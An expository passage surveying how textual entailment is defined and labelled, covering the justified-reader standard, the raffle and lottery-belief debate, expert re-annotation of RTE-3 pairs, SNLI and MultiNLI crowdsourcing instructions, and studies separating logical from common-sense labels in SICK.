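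The last pair in the sequence is "John entered a million-ticket raffle" and "John lost the raffle". A reader would be justified in inferring that John most probably lost, so the hypothesis follows under any definition that requires only high probability. Korman and colleagues think it should not follow, since someone has to win and the premise gives no good reason to think it wasn't John. They therefore delete "most probably" from the definition. Under the version they defend, the justified-reader standard, H follows from T if a person reading T would typically be justified in inferring what H expresses from what T expresses.

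The deletion changes some answers. The first RTE guidelines accepted very probable inferences, as Poliak records, so the raffle pair would be True under them. Under the justified-reader standard, a writer can keep the inference by weakening the conclusion to "John probably lost the raffle". This helps someone checking an argument, because the conclusion then includes the word "probably", which they have to account for in later steps.

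### Inferring without believing

Korman and colleagues also considered defining entailment by what a reader would be justified in believing on the basis of T, but rejected this because people often reason from claims they think are false. From "The moon is made of green cheese" it follows that the moon is made of cheese, but reading the first sentence gives nobody a reason to believe the second. A pacifist who believes that killing is always wrong may realise that this implies that killing a life-threatening tapeworm is wrong. She is justified in making that inference, and it gives her a reason to abandon the principle. Mathematicians reason in the same way when they assume a claim to derive an absurdity from it.

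Korman and colleagues explain "inferring" as reasoning from one proposition to another, which a person can do without believing either. In one of their examples, a witness testifies that she and the suspect were at a friend's house at 7:30 pm on April 2, 2015, and later testifies that they were at the gym at that same time. Each claim follows from her testimony, although nobody should believe both. Under both the justified-reader standard and the strict one, a checker can accept a step without accepting its premises, so an argument made entirely of acceptable steps can still have a false conclusion.

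What a reader is justified in inferring depends on what she knows, so Korman and colleagues make their final definition relative to a group of readers. H follows from T relative to a group if a member who read T would typically be justified in inferring H. A chemist who reads "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" is justified in inferring that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, because she knows that the name and the formula refer to the same compound, but most other people are not. New Zealanders can infer from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that he is from New Zealand, while many foreigners have never heard of the city. This definition suits a search engine whose designers know who will use it, but it can count pairs as entailments that Korman and colleagues wanted to exclude. Students in an introductory logic course learn a short derivation of any sentence from a contradiction, so relative to them,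 "El Paso is the capital of Texas" arguably does follow from the contradiction about Oswego.

### Long proofs and added sentences

Strict entailment is transitive. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, because any situation in which A is true is one in which B is true, and therefore one in which C is true. Korman and colleagues argue that textual entailment is not transitive. Suppose someone writes out the 100-step proof so that each line follows trivially from the line before. Each line then textually entails the next, so if textual entailment were transitive, the axioms would textually entail the theorem. But a typical reader who sees only the axioms is not justified in inferring the theorem. Someone who asked a search engine whether every non-prime whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes would be disappointed to get a list of the axioms of set theory, even though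 the answer follows from them.

By "justified", Korman and colleagues mean that the reader has the reasons herself. A justification can exist without a particular person having it. If every news channel has reported that Smith was found guilty, there is a justification for believing that he was, but someone who hasn't followed the news does not have it. Likewise, the proof is a justification for inferring the theorem, but a reader who doesn't know the proof does not have that justification.

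The argument works for an obscure theorem, but less well for the one about primes. Many people who have studied mathematics know that the theorem about primes has a proof, even if they couldn't reproduce it. Korman and colleagues let readers use their knowledge that Paris is in France, and they give no reason for excluding this knowledge. The argument also implies that some line in the proof is the first that typical readers could not infer directly from the axioms. Which line that is must depend on how quick the readers are, and Korman and colleagues do not suggest a way to find it.

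This failure of transitivity is fairly harmless for someone checking a written argument. The theorem is still true whenever the axioms are, and a reader who has followed all 100 lines has the justification she lacked at the start. In a chain of merely probable steps, by contrast, the conclusion may well be false. Still, the example shows that the justified-reader standard combines the question of whether the conclusion follows with the question of whether a reader can tell that it does, and a checker may want to keep the two apart. If an AI system jumps from the axioms straight to the theorem, the step passes the strict standard but fails the justified-reader one. A checker who can't see the connection should ask for the missing lines, since she has found no error.

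Korman and colleagues also argue that textual entailment is not monotonic, which means that adding information to the premise can remove a conclusion. Strict entailment is monotonic, because an extra premise can only reduce the number of situations to consider. They quote the children's book *The Giving Tree*, in which a boy cuts down a tree's trunk to make a boat. The text says "And the tree was happy", which entails that the tree was happy, but this no longer follows once the next sentence, "But not really", is added. Similarly, "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, but not if the text first says that Bill was late because he had once again forgotten to set his alarm.

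The example about Bill separates the two standards less clearly than it seems to. Korman and colleagues assume that the sarcastic sentence expresses the proposition that Bill is irresponsible. If so, the extra sentence changes what the original sentence claims, and a strict checker who understood the sarcasm would also say the conclusion no longer follows.

Their crash example makes the point better. If the writer continues "indeed, perhaps all of them did", she still claims that most of the passengers survived, but readers are no longer justified in inferring that some died. Someone checking an argument in order may therefore have to return to a step she accepted by the justified-reader standard, whereas nothing the writer adds later can undo a step she correctly accepted by the strict standard, provided that the sentences keep their meaning.

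### Who decides what is justified

Korman and colleagues specify whose inferences matter, but not who decides whether those inferences are justified. The raffle shows why this is important. In *Lottery judgments* (2018), Ebert, Smith and Durbach asked native English speakers recruited online about Harry, who has one lottery ticket and missed the announcement of the result. He believes he has lost because the chance of winning was one in 14 million. Of those who answered, 83% said Harry was justified in believing this. In a second survey, about a raffle with a one-in-10,000 chance of winning, the figure was 82%.

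Ebert and colleagues tested whether people who called the belief that Harry's ticket had lost justified were thinking of the safer belief that he had very likely lost. 94% called the safer belief justified. Some participants were asked about it first, to help them notice the difference, but this had almost no effect. Of these participants, 82% still said the belief that the ticket had lost was justified, compared with 84% of the others.

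These questions were about believing, which Korman and colleagues distinguish from inferring. But they drew that distinction to allow for inferences from premises the reader rejects, and Harry accepts his premise. If he may believe he lost purely because of the odds, it is hard to see why he may not infer it from them. So if typical readers decided what counts as justified, the raffle pair would probably meet the definition, even though Korman and colleagues designed it to exclude the pair. They might have done better to ask whether a reader could come to know the hypothesis in this way. In the one-in-10,000 raffle, only 14% of respondents said Harry knew he had lost, even though the survey had told them he had lost.

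Philosophers do not agree on the question either. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith, who also worked on the surveys, sides with Korman and colleagues. He begins with a well-known paradox about a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. Anyone who may conclude from the odds that ticket 1 lost may conclude the same about every other ticket. Together, these conclusions imply that every ticket lost, which contradicts the fact that one won. Some philosophers, including Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley, accept each separate conclusion but deny that a person may always combine justified conclusions. Smith accepts that a person may always combine them, but denies that the odds justify any of the conclusions about individual tickets.

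Smith's view is easier to apply to a long argument, because later steps routinely combine earlier conclusions. He also has a good argument for it that does not depend on the paradox. If Harry overheard a stranger say that Harry's ticket had won, he would immediately be as justified in believing this as anything else the stranger said. His earlier belief that he had lost would not count against it, which suggests that he had no real justification for that belief.

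In disputed cases, the word "justified" mostly leaves the question open. Kyburg and Smith could both adopt the definition of Korman and colleagues and still disagree about the raffle. The definition does let a judge overrule a common mistake, and it requires readers to have the reasons themselves. But a checker told to accept any step a reader would be justified in making would still have to decide how much risk a justified inference may carry.

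### The raffle and the implicature

Korman and colleagues reject the inference that John lost the raffle, although it is wrong only once in a million times. They accept the inference from "Most of the passengers survived" to "Some of the passengers died", which is surely wrong more often. A reporter may write "most" because nobody has traced the remaining passengers yet. Korman and colleagues reply that such a reporter would normally say so, but reporters do not always do this. A lower chance of error therefore cannot be what makes the second inference acceptable.

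Smith's idea of normic support could explain the difference, although he does not discuss implicatures. He suggests that evidence supports a conclusion, in the sense that matters for justification, if the conclusion is true in all the most normal situations in which the evidence holds. The raffle inference fails this test because all results of a fair raffle are equally normal, so a win for John would need no special explanation. The implicature passes because if a well-informed writer said that most of the passengers survived when they all did, her choice of word would need explaining. The inference that Priya made tea after boiling the kettle also passes, if it would take something unusual, such as an interruption, to stop her.

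Normic support does not remove a second difficulty. Taken literally, the justified-reader standard excludes the implicatures that Korman and colleagues count among the advantages of defining entailment by inference. Readers can infer from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died only because the writer chose "most" over "all". But to exclude the inference from bad grammar, Korman and colleagues had required readers to reason only from the proposition that the text expresses. They say that the sentence would be true if everyone had survived, so the proposition does not include the claim that anyone died. An investigator who has so far traced 60 survivors among 100 passengers knows that most of them survived, but this alone gives her no reason to conclude that any of the others are dead.

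They could say that the sentence expresses "most but not all", much as they say that the sarcastic sentence about Bill expresses that he is irresponsible. But then the hypothesis would also follow by the strict standard, and the example would no longer count against that standard. Alternatively, they could let readers reason from the writer's choice of words, and exclude the inference from bad grammar by asking, as Zaenen and colleagues do, what the writer has committed herself to. Someone who writes "most" normally means her readers to gather that some passengers died, while whoever wrote "All your base are belong to us" was not trying to tell readers anything about his English.

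## What logic and linguistics experts found in the RTE-3 answers

Korman and colleagues chose their examples as counterexamples to definitions, so they could not say how often ordinary labelled pairs fail the strict standard. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *Improving the precision of natural textual entailment problem datasets*, estimated this from a random sample of 150 pairs in the development data of the third RTE challenge (RTE-3). All 150 had the official label "yes", and experts in logic or linguistics judged them again.

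Each expert judged 30 pairs, with three experts per pair. Their instructions were to watch especially for missing premises. Experts who answered "yes" could write down any unstated premise they had relied on, and those who answered "no" could give a reason. Collecting the answers took nearly six months, and to finish, the two researchers each had to judge a set of 30 themselves.

One expert skipped a pair, which left 449 judgments. Of these, 223 were a plain "yes" and 146 were a "yes" that depended on a missing premise. The other 80 were "no", 47 of them with a reason. So the experts had some doubt in half of their judgments, although the challenge had counted all these pairs as entailments.

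Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then read all the answers and gave each pair a final verdict. They accepted 44 pairs as they stood, accepted 64 only with a missing premise, and rejected 42. They were harsher than the experts, rejecting 28% of the pairs when only 18% of the experts' individual judgments were "no". When a minority of the experts had noticed a gap that seemed real, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis sided with the minority. This makes sense under the strict standard, since one counterexample is enough to refute an entailment, however many people overlook it. But it also makes the final figures depend heavily on two people's judgment.

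### The kinds of error

The most common specific error was treating a claim as true. In one pair, the British Medical Association warns that mental health problems in children and adolescents are on the rise, and the hypothesis is that such problems are increasing in the young. The hypothesis follows only if the association is right. Zaenen and colleagues had made the same complaint about the al Qaida pair.

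In other pairs, the annotators treated an intention or a permission as a fact. One text says that the footballer Wilkins "was allowed to leave" Milan in 1987 to join Paris Saint-Germain, and the hypothesis is that he left that year. He could have been allowed to leave but stayed. In a few pairs, the annotators treated the past as the present. One text reports that the Dutch coalition government has collapsed and names its three parties, and the hypothesis is that three parties form a Dutch coalition government.

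Five errors involved monotonicity, the property that determines whether a detail can safely be dropped from a sentence. In one pair, the text calls Qin Shi Huang "the first emperor of a unified China", and the hypothesis calls him the first emperor of China. Dropping "unified" is unsafe after "first", just as the first left-handed president need not be the first president. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis had expected more monotonicity errors because such errors are subtle. They suggest that the original annotators watched for them, since most RTE pairs require some reasoning of this kind.

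The experts call a looser category pragmatic strengthening. Here a reader takes the text to mean more than it says, relying on an assumption that is false in general but sensible in context. For example, one text says that an atomic bomb "was exploded on Hiroshima" in August 1945, and the hypothesis is that a bomb was dropped on the city. The hypothesis doesn't strictly follow, because a bomb can explode without being dropped. A reader who accepts this pair is judging whether the person who wrote it meant the hypothesis to follow, rather than whether it does.

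An earlier version of the study, *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems* (2018), has an appendix with the final verdict on every pair. Checking the listed errors against it gives these totals:

| Kind of error | Pairs listed | Final verdict "no" | Final verdict "yes", with a missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim taken as truth | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Intention or permission taken as fact | 8 | 5 | 3 |
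| Past taken as present | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong use of monotonicity | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pragmatic strengthening | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Four pairs appear under two headings, and two of the numbers listed under "past taken as present" match no pair in the appendix. Appeals to authority, the first row, explain 5 of the 42 rejected pairs, or about an eighth. The paper counts 12 and concludes that they explain more than a quarter of the errors, but 7 of those 12 pairs were not rejected, including the medical association's warning and two statements by the US Food and Drug Administration.

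The five kinds cover 22 of the 42 rejected pairs. Some of the other 20 are simple labeling mistakes. One pair's label is wrong under any of the standards because the text says that India and Pakistan have fought three wars, "two over possession of Kashmir", while the hypothesis says that they fought all three over Kashmir.

Many of the others are wrong only under the strict standard. The organisers of the first challenge had knowingly accepted a government's claim as support for the fact claimed. Their guidelines, which Poliak quotes, also told annotators to ignore tense, because the two texts might come from different dates. If the RTE-3 annotators followed the same rule, they were right to accept the Dutch coalition example. The 28% is therefore an estimate of the share of "yes" labels that a strict checker should reject, and it overstates how often the annotators broke their own rules.

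Researchers who wanted programs to reproduce the labels treated some of these inferences as knowledge the programs needed. Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, studied 100 "yes" pairs from the test data and found that the vast majority needed significant world knowledge. They list inferring X from "decided to X" and from "a survey shows that X" among the useful patterns. A program that learned both patterns would do well in the challenge, but both are listed as errors in the table.

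### The same gap and different votes

In one pair, the text describes Philip Morris as the group "that makes Marlboro", and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. Two experts answered "yes", provided that making a product involves owning the brand. The third answered "no" because making a product does not imply owning the brand. All three noticed the same missing premise and disagreed only about whether a reader may supply it. The final verdict was "no", which seems right, since companies often make products under licence.

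Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that whether an expert had any doubt is more revealing than whether she voted "yes" or "no". They supported this with Fleiss's kappa, which extends the agreement measure used in the first RTE challenge to more than two judges. Kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is how often two experts agreed on a pair and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how common each answer was overall. It was 0.21 when "yes, if" was counted as "yes", and 0.33 when "yes, if" was grouped with "no" as a doubt.

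Regrouping turns the Philip Morris pair from a split vote into a unanimous one. But it splits the experts on a pair where one wrote a plain "yes" and the other two wrote "yes, if". A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that regrouping created more disagreement than it removed. Before regrouping, about 82% of the judgments were some form of "yes", so two experts would have agreed by chance 71% of the time, and a kappa of 0.21 means that they actually agreed about 77% of the time. After regrouping, doubtful and certain judgments were almost equally common, so chance agreement was 50%, and a kappa of 0.33 means actual agreement of about 67%.

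The experts therefore agreed less often after the regrouping, and kappa rose only because chance agreement fell even more. That is a legitimate reason for kappa to rise, but it does not confirm that experts usually see the same gap and vote differently. The premises they wrote down are better evidence because they show directly when two experts saw the same gap.

### How far to trust the verdicts

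In 48% of the pairs, all three experts agreed on whether there was any doubt, against the 25% expected from tossing coins. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis call this agreement good, which is generous for a kappa of 0.33. The judges in the first RTE challenge had reached 0.6 before the organisers discarded any pairs. Agreement this low gives little reason to rely on the experts' verdict for any single pair.

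Some of the final verdicts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Argentina announced that it had decided to lift restrictions on British imports, and the verdict is "yes", it lifted them, on the premise that announcing the decision was enough. Britain agreed to lift a military zone by March 31, but the verdict is "no", partly because Britain might not have kept its promise. In another pair, a man's parents consent on August 8 to doctors turning off his life support, and the hypothesis is that he died that day. The verdict is "yes", on the premises that turning off life support always causes death and that the doctors did it the same day. But patients sometimes survive, so the first premise is false in general, as is the premise about dropping bombs, which led to a "no".

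At least one verdict seems too strict. If crew members escorted some passengers off a ship in wheelchairs, it surely follows that "wheelchairs were used to lead passengers off the ship". The verdict is "no", on the grounds that "passengers" without "some" means all the passengers. In a report of a single event, a plural like this normally doesn't mean all. For example, "firefighters carried children out of the building" is true even if other children walked. The same reading would also have ruled out a hypothesis about "male mice" that the researchers accepted as a plain "yes", although its text describes only one group of mice in a study.

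The choice of experts probably pushed the results towards strictness too. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis recruited them from their own contacts, and the few they name include Robin Cooper, who had worked on the original FraCaS project. People told to look for missing premises will also find more of them than people who aren't. With only 150 pairs, sampling error alone leaves a margin of about seven percentage points either way on the 28%.

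Every pair in the sample was labeled "yes", so the study can measure false acceptances by the strict standard but not false rejections. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the design of the challenge encouraged false acceptance, because annotators tend to balance the two answers and will relax their standard if they run short of entailments.

### A second count, by type of argument

In *Decomposing Semantic Inferences*, Cabrio and Magnini (2013) reached a much more favourable figure for the fifth challenge. Their sample contained 243 pairs, 117 of them officially labelled as entailments, and they sorted these using categories from a logic textbook. An argument is deductive if it meets the strict standard, inductive if the premises only make the conclusion probable, and abductive if the conclusion is a guess that would explain the premises.

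The experts classed 86 of the 117 entailments as deductive, 21 as inductive and 10 as abductive. In one abductive pair, the text says that a Vatican cardinal reported that the Pope is sorry for how people interpreted a speech. The hypothesis is that the Pope works with the cardinal, which would explain why the cardinal was speaking for him. The official annotators were inconsistent about such guesses, labelling another 12 abductive pairs "unknown".

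On these figures, 73% of the entailments were strict, compared with the 29% that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis accepted without a missing premise. Better data in the fifth challenge may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also applied the strict standard differently. Cabrio and Magnini's example of a deductive argument goes from the Swedish court's announcement that Princess Victoria "was to be married in 2010" to the hypothesis that she will get married in 2010, although the wedding could have been called off. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis rejected an almost identical inference, from "the Baltic countries are set to join the European Union" to the hypothesis that they will join.

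Background knowledge probably explains much of the rest. Cabrio and Magnini recorded 66 uses of common background knowledge or general inference in the 117 entailments, but classed only 31 pairs as less than deductive. Many of the arguments they classed as deductive must therefore have relied on facts that the text did not state. A second annotator sorted 90 of the pairs independently, and the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.75. This suggests that two people who share a sense of what can be left unsaid can apply the strict definition consistently with each other and still differ widely from another team.

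### Asking judges to write out what they assumed

The method that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis used may be more useful than their percentages. When a hypothesis was a well-known fact, such as that Wilkins left Milan in 1987 or that an American crew dropped a bomb on Hiroshima, their experts set this knowledge aside and answered "no". But they kept using other knowledge of the world in the same task. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis describe them as second-guessing the test, trying to work out which facts they were supposed to forget. Judges do not have to guess this if they can list the facts they used.

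Others had already tried writing out the missing knowledge. In *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, LoBue and Yates (2011) took 108 pairs from the fifth challenge that knowledge of language alone could not settle. One of the two researchers spent more than three months writing a step-by-step argument for each pair. In the simplest, a woman has had octuplets and has six other children, and the hypothesis is that she has 14. The missing premises are that octuplets are eight children and that eight plus six is 14. In *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You*, Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010) recommended that annotators always record the steps behind a label, so that they could settle disagreements more easily.

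LoBue and Yates's arguments needed 221 statements about the world, many of them much less certain than arithmetic. One is that a painter who has some connection with a painting most likely painted it. LoBue and Yates acknowledge that their rules are usually, not always, true. As with the premise about making tea, leaving out "most likely" would make the hypothesis follow strictly, but it would also make the premise false.

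A written premise shows what a judge assumed, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it. A premise of the form "if the text is true, so is the hypothesis" would close any gap, and the one that two experts supplied for Philip Morris is close to that. Writing the premise down gives people who disagree a specific claim to argue about, such as that a company always owns the brands it makes.

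The work is slow, taking an expert several minutes per pair. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis hoped to speed it up by turning it into a game for the public, in which one player tries to build an inference that has no counterexample and an opponent tries to find one.

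## Crowdsourced labels and what "definitely true" came to mean

By 2015 researchers wanted hundreds of thousands of pairs to train neural networks, but experts need several minutes to write out the missing premises of a single pair. Researchers instead paid people online to write and label sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the first collection of this size, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 workers produced its 570,152 pairs. Manning, who had defended the judgment of untrained people in 2006, co-wrote the paper.

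### What the workers were told

Each worker saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. The instructions were to write three new captions using "only the caption and what you know about the world". One had to be "definitely a true description of the photo", one might be true, and one had to be definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, and the three new ones became hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction.

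"Definitely" suggests the strict standard, but "what you know about the world" lets the worker rely on unstated premises. Even the sample answer needs one, because some sports fields are indoors and so it doesn't strictly follow that the dogs are outdoors. A worker who took the example as a guide would have learned to ignore such remote exceptions.

Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, confirms that the workers had no annotation manual and that the labels reflect their intuitive judgments. He sorted 100 random pairs by hand and found that 47 required commonsense knowledge. Of these, 17 were entailments, about half of all the entailments in his sample. In one example, the premise is that a girl makes a snow angel and the hypothesis is that she is playing in snow. The hypothesis doesn't strictly follow, since a child actor might make a snow angel without playing, but hardly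 anyone would hesitate to infer it.

The contradiction label also depends on assuming that the two sentences are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues therefore had workers treat both captions as descriptions of one photo. According to Stanford lecture slides, the resulting rule is that a pair is labeled a contradiction if the two sentences "probably describe a different photo". So all five workers who judged the pair agreed that "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road". In an argument, two such sentences could easily both be true, so a checker would be wrong to call them contradictory.

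Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method to build MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten kinds of speech and writing, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Workers given the non-fiction prompt had to write a sentence that was "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line", and could again use what they knew about the world.

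Williams and colleagues describe an entailed hypothesis as "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". The prompt they print contains neither "necessarily" nor "appropriate". They don't explain "appropriate", but they may have been thinking of premises that are not statements, since transcribed conversation is full of questions and fragments. Being appropriate is a much weaker requirement than being true, because a remark can be an appropriate response and still be false.

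To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues showed about a tenth of the SNLI pairs to four more workers each and took the majority of the five labels as the official label. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs. Fleiss's kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.60 for the neutral label, which requires workers to decide how much doubt is enough. Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on MultiNLI and found that all five labels agreed on 58.2% of the pairs checked. The MultiNLI workers also earned a dollar whenever they matched the researchers' own label on a small set of test pairs. This bonus encouraged careful work, but it also rewarded workers for guessing how strict the researchers were.

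Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about what standard these labels represent. In a 2024 survey, Reto Gubelmann and colleagues noticed the words "definitely" and "necessarily" and concluded that both datasets are best "conceived as aiming at deductive validity", the strict standard (quoted in Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, *Reverse-engineering NLI*, 2026). But 2020 lecture slides from Stanford, where researchers created SNLI, describe the task as "Commonsense reasoning, rather than strict logic".

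The slides better describe what the workers did. Gubelmann and colleagues could reply that an inference is valid once the worker's knowledge of the world counts as an extra premise. But the workers didn't record that knowledge, so nobody can tell whether a given label relies on a fact about snow angels or on a guess about what the girl was feeling.

### Three readings of the labels

Blanck and colleagues tried to work out which logical relation the labels express. They compared three definitions, in which P is the premise and H the hypothesis:

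| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | P ⊃ H | P ⊃ ¬H | ¬(P ⊃ H) ∧ ¬(P ⊃ ¬H) |
| Strict conditional | □(P ⊃ H) | □(P ⊃ ¬H) | ◇(P ∧ H) ∧ ◇(P ∧ ¬H) |
| Strict conditional with a possible premise | ◇P ∧ □(P ⊃ H) | ◇P ∧ □(P ⊃ ¬H) | □¬P ∨ (◇(P ∧ H) ∧ ◇(P ∧ ¬H)) |

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". As before, □ means "in every possible situation", and ◇ means "in at least one".

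If entailment and contradiction are defined with the material conditional, no pair can be neutral. A neutral pair would need both P ⊃ H and P ⊃ ¬H to be false. But the first is false only if H is false, and the second only if H is true, so H would have to be both. If the dogs are running through the field, either some puppies are chasing a stick, which makes the pair an entailment, or none are, which makes it a contradiction. Blanck and colleagues point out that some researchers had defined entailment and contradiction this way without noticing the problem.

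The strict conditional allows neutral pairs because it considers more than one situation. In some situations where dogs run through a field, puppies chase a stick, and in others none do. But, as Korman and colleagues had objected, an impossible premise then entails everything, so it also contradicts everything.

The third reading removes this overlap by requiring that the premise could be true. If the premise couldn't be true, every hypothesis is neutral, so each pair gets exactly one label. Blanck and colleagues chose this condition because SNLI's premises are captions of real photos, and anything photographed must be possible.

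All three readings leave open how much the reader may take for granted. Since the workers could use their knowledge of the world, Blanck and colleagues suggest that □ should cover only situations similar enough to the real one, but they do not say how similar. The second reading is the strict standard if □ covers every conceivable situation, but if it covers only those in which nothing unusual happens, Priya's tea follows from her kettle and teabags. A dataset could therefore fit one of these formulas perfectly and still contain inferences that a strict checker should reject.

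### Swapping the premise and the hypothesis

To compare the readings, Blanck and colleagues looked for principles that hold on one reading and fail on another. One is that if a first sentence contradicts a second, the second contradicts the first. This holds for the strict conditional, where contradiction means that the two sentences are never true together, whatever their order. It can fail on the reading that requires the premise to be possible. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is awake and not awake", but the second sentence can't be true, so as a premise it is neutral towards every hypothesis. On the third reading, we can predict only that the swapped pair will not be an entailment.

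Blanck and colleagues used a language model instead of people to judge swapped pairs. They trained a version of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, on SNLI and assumed that it had learned the standard behind the labels. For technical reasons, they replaced 75,000 of the training pairs with pairs that a larger model had written from similar instructions. They then took 3,023 test pairs that the trained model had correctly labelled as contradictions, swapped the sentences in each pair, and had the model label them again.

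The model labelled 79.5% of the swapped pairs as contradictions, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailments. It matched the strict conditional's prediction 79.5% of the time and the third reading's prediction 99.6% of the time. Other principles gave a similar pattern. Blanck and colleagues concluded that the third reading fits the model better, though they could not fully separate the two readings.

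This comparison is biased towards the third reading. Its prediction allows two of the three labels, while the strict conditional allows only one, so even random guesses would fit it better. More importantly, the two readings disagree only about sentences that cannot be true. The workers had to write captions that were false of the photo, such as "The man is sleeping", but these could be true of another photo. When each sentence could be true on its own, both readings require a contradiction to remain a contradiction after the swap, so most of the 20.1% count against both.

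Wording accounts for some of these neutral labels. Blanck and colleagues read 50 of the swapped pairs that the model called neutral, and in 25 of them the swap had put "The man ..." before "A man ...". English speakers normally introduce someone with "a" and then switch to "the", so in the reverse order "a man" sounds like someone new. In another 7, the original label was doubtful. The result also depended on the added training data. When a different model, Llama 3.3, wrote the 75,000 replacement pairs, 87.3% of the swapped pairs stayed contradictions.

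A test of chains seems more informative for someone checking an argument. When the model labelled a first sentence as entailing a second, and the second as entailing a third, it also labelled the first as entailing the third 96.8% of the time. Both readings and the strict standard predict this.

But a model can score well on such tests without comparing the two sentences. Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022) warned in *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference* that models trained for this task may be learning shallow shortcuts instead of inference. On the SNLI test, a version of the model that saw only the hypotheses scored about 70 out of 100, compared with about 91 for the full model. Blanck and colleagues noticed that the full model also tended to repeat whatever label a hypothesis had received earlier. In a chain of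 two entailments, the final sentence has already been labelled an entailment once, so this tendency alone would produce many of the right answers.

Two of the researchers also judged 20 chained pairs themselves and disagreed with the label that the chain implied in 5 of them. In one, two steps labelled as entailments led from a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall to the hypothesis "There's a man outdoors". Both researchers called the direct inference neutral, since the man could be standing in a shower.

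### Separate labels for logic and common sense

Researchers can collect a separate label for each standard. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, did this for SICK, a set of 9,927 sentence pairs based on simplified photo captions. Crowd workers had labelled the pairs in 2014, and members of the team had been correcting the dataset for years. One problem was that many contradictions held in only one direction, mostly because workers had no rule for deciding whether "a man" in both sentences was the same man.

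Kalouli and colleagues first tried to fix such problems with more detailed guidelines. This worked for grammatical errors and for deciding who "a man" was, but not for pairs such as "The woman is cutting a tomato" and "The woman is slicing a tomato". She could be cutting it into cubes, but most people wouldn't think of that. The team concluded that annotators had to choose between two reasonable ways of judging, so they allowed both a logical label, the one a judge or mathematician would give, and a common-sense label, the one a "person on the street" would give. The tomato pair is logically neutral but an entailment by common sense. The common-sense label could also vary from person to person, as earlier proposals for graded labels had recommended.

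The team used five logic-based programs to help settle the easy pairs. It accepted a label of entailment or contradiction if at least three programs gave the same label as the original workers, and a neutral label if all five did. The five researchers annotated the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand over two years, with three of them judging each pair. The two labels differed for 307 of these pairs, or about one in ten.

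The logical labels suggest that the original crowd workers were wrong about 277 of the roughly 2,800 usable pairs they had called entailments, again about one in ten. Even under the common-sense labels, they were wrong about 158. The error rate should be lower for SICK than for the RTE-3 pairs, of which Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis had rejected 28%, because SICK's creators had removed most names, tenses and specialised facts from the captions.

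Kalouli and colleagues expected complete agreement on logic and disagreement on common sense. But three researchers who had trained together on 345 pairs reached a kappa of only 0.635 for the logical labels of the pairs they annotated by hand. Only 15 of those pairs received more than one common-sense label. The two results are not strictly comparable, since annotators could choose to give only one of the labels, but they provide little support for the idea that annotators agree more easily on logic than on common sense.

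One reason may be that the logical label does not quite match the strict standard. Kalouli and colleagues decided that two events contradict each other logically if they are highly unlikely to happen at the same time. They therefore allow "A man is dancing" to contradict "A man is speaking" by logic, but call the pair neutral by common sense because people often talk while they dance. The pair is also neutral under the strict standard, since one man who speaks while dancing is a counterexample. In other pairs, the two labels reflect two meanings of a word. A person folding a "sheet" may be folding paper or bed linen, and a checker has to find out which before applying any standard.

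The corrected labels also show which standard the original workers had leaned towards. Kalouli and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three versions of the data and tested it on 149 pairs whose two labels differed:

| Labels used for training | Matched the logical label | Matched the common-sense label |
|---|---|---|
| Original crowd labels | 36.2% | 48.4% |
| Logical labels | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Common-sense labels | 35.5% | 49.5% |

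A model trained on the original labels behaved almost exactly like one trained on common-sense labels. No version matched either label on even half of these pairs, although all scored above 83% on the full test set. Such pairs are so rare that a model can get nearly all of them wrong without much effect on its overall score.

Kalouli and colleagues also tested whether untrained people can distinguish the two standards. They chose 100 MultiNLI pairs on which the original workers had disagreed, and asked ten people to label each pair twice, once as a judge in court and once as a person on the street. When people answered as a person on the street, the majority label was entailment for 55 pairs. When they answered as a judge, 10 of these stayed entailments, 38 became neutral, and 7 were tied. In one of the 38, the magazine *Slate* announces that it will mostly not publish next week, "the third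 and last of our traditional summer weeks off". The hypothesis is that *Slate* won't be published much this summer, which a judge might question because three weeks are a small part of a summer.

Asking the same person for two labels side by side suggests that the labels should sometimes differ. Still, participants gave matching labels to 45 of the 100 pairs, so they were not changing every answer. The pairs were also unusually contentious, so the experiment can't show how often the two standards would differ in ordinary text.

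### Separate labels for explicit and implied entailment

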